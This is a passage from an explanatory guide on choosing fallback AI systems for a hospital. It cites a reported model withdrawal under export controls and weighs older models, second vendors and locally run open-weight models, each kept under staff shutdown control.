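**A guaranteed fallback** is the only one of these terms that helps when the developer has no choice about withdrawing a model. In June, export controls made Anthropic withdraw Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and Indian developers lost access overnight, according to Constantin. Masnick (2026) reports that a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards, prompted the order, and that Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, had alerted the government. No contract could have required Anthropic to disobey the order, and an independent reviewer couldn't have reversed it.

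A customer should therefore ask which events could disable its main system and its fallback together. An older model from the same developer would help if the new version had a fault, and Anthropic's other models kept running in June. An older model might not help if a government acted against the developer itself. A model from a second company, preferably in another country, protects against more of these events, but the hospital has to test both systems and train its staff on them, and someone has to maintain the second one while it is unused.

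An open-weight model on the hospital's own computers is the hardest fallback for anyone else to take away. That also means nobody outside the hospital can stop it if it turns out to be dangerous, so the hospital would have to watch for warnings itself and give the senior nurse the same power to switch it off.
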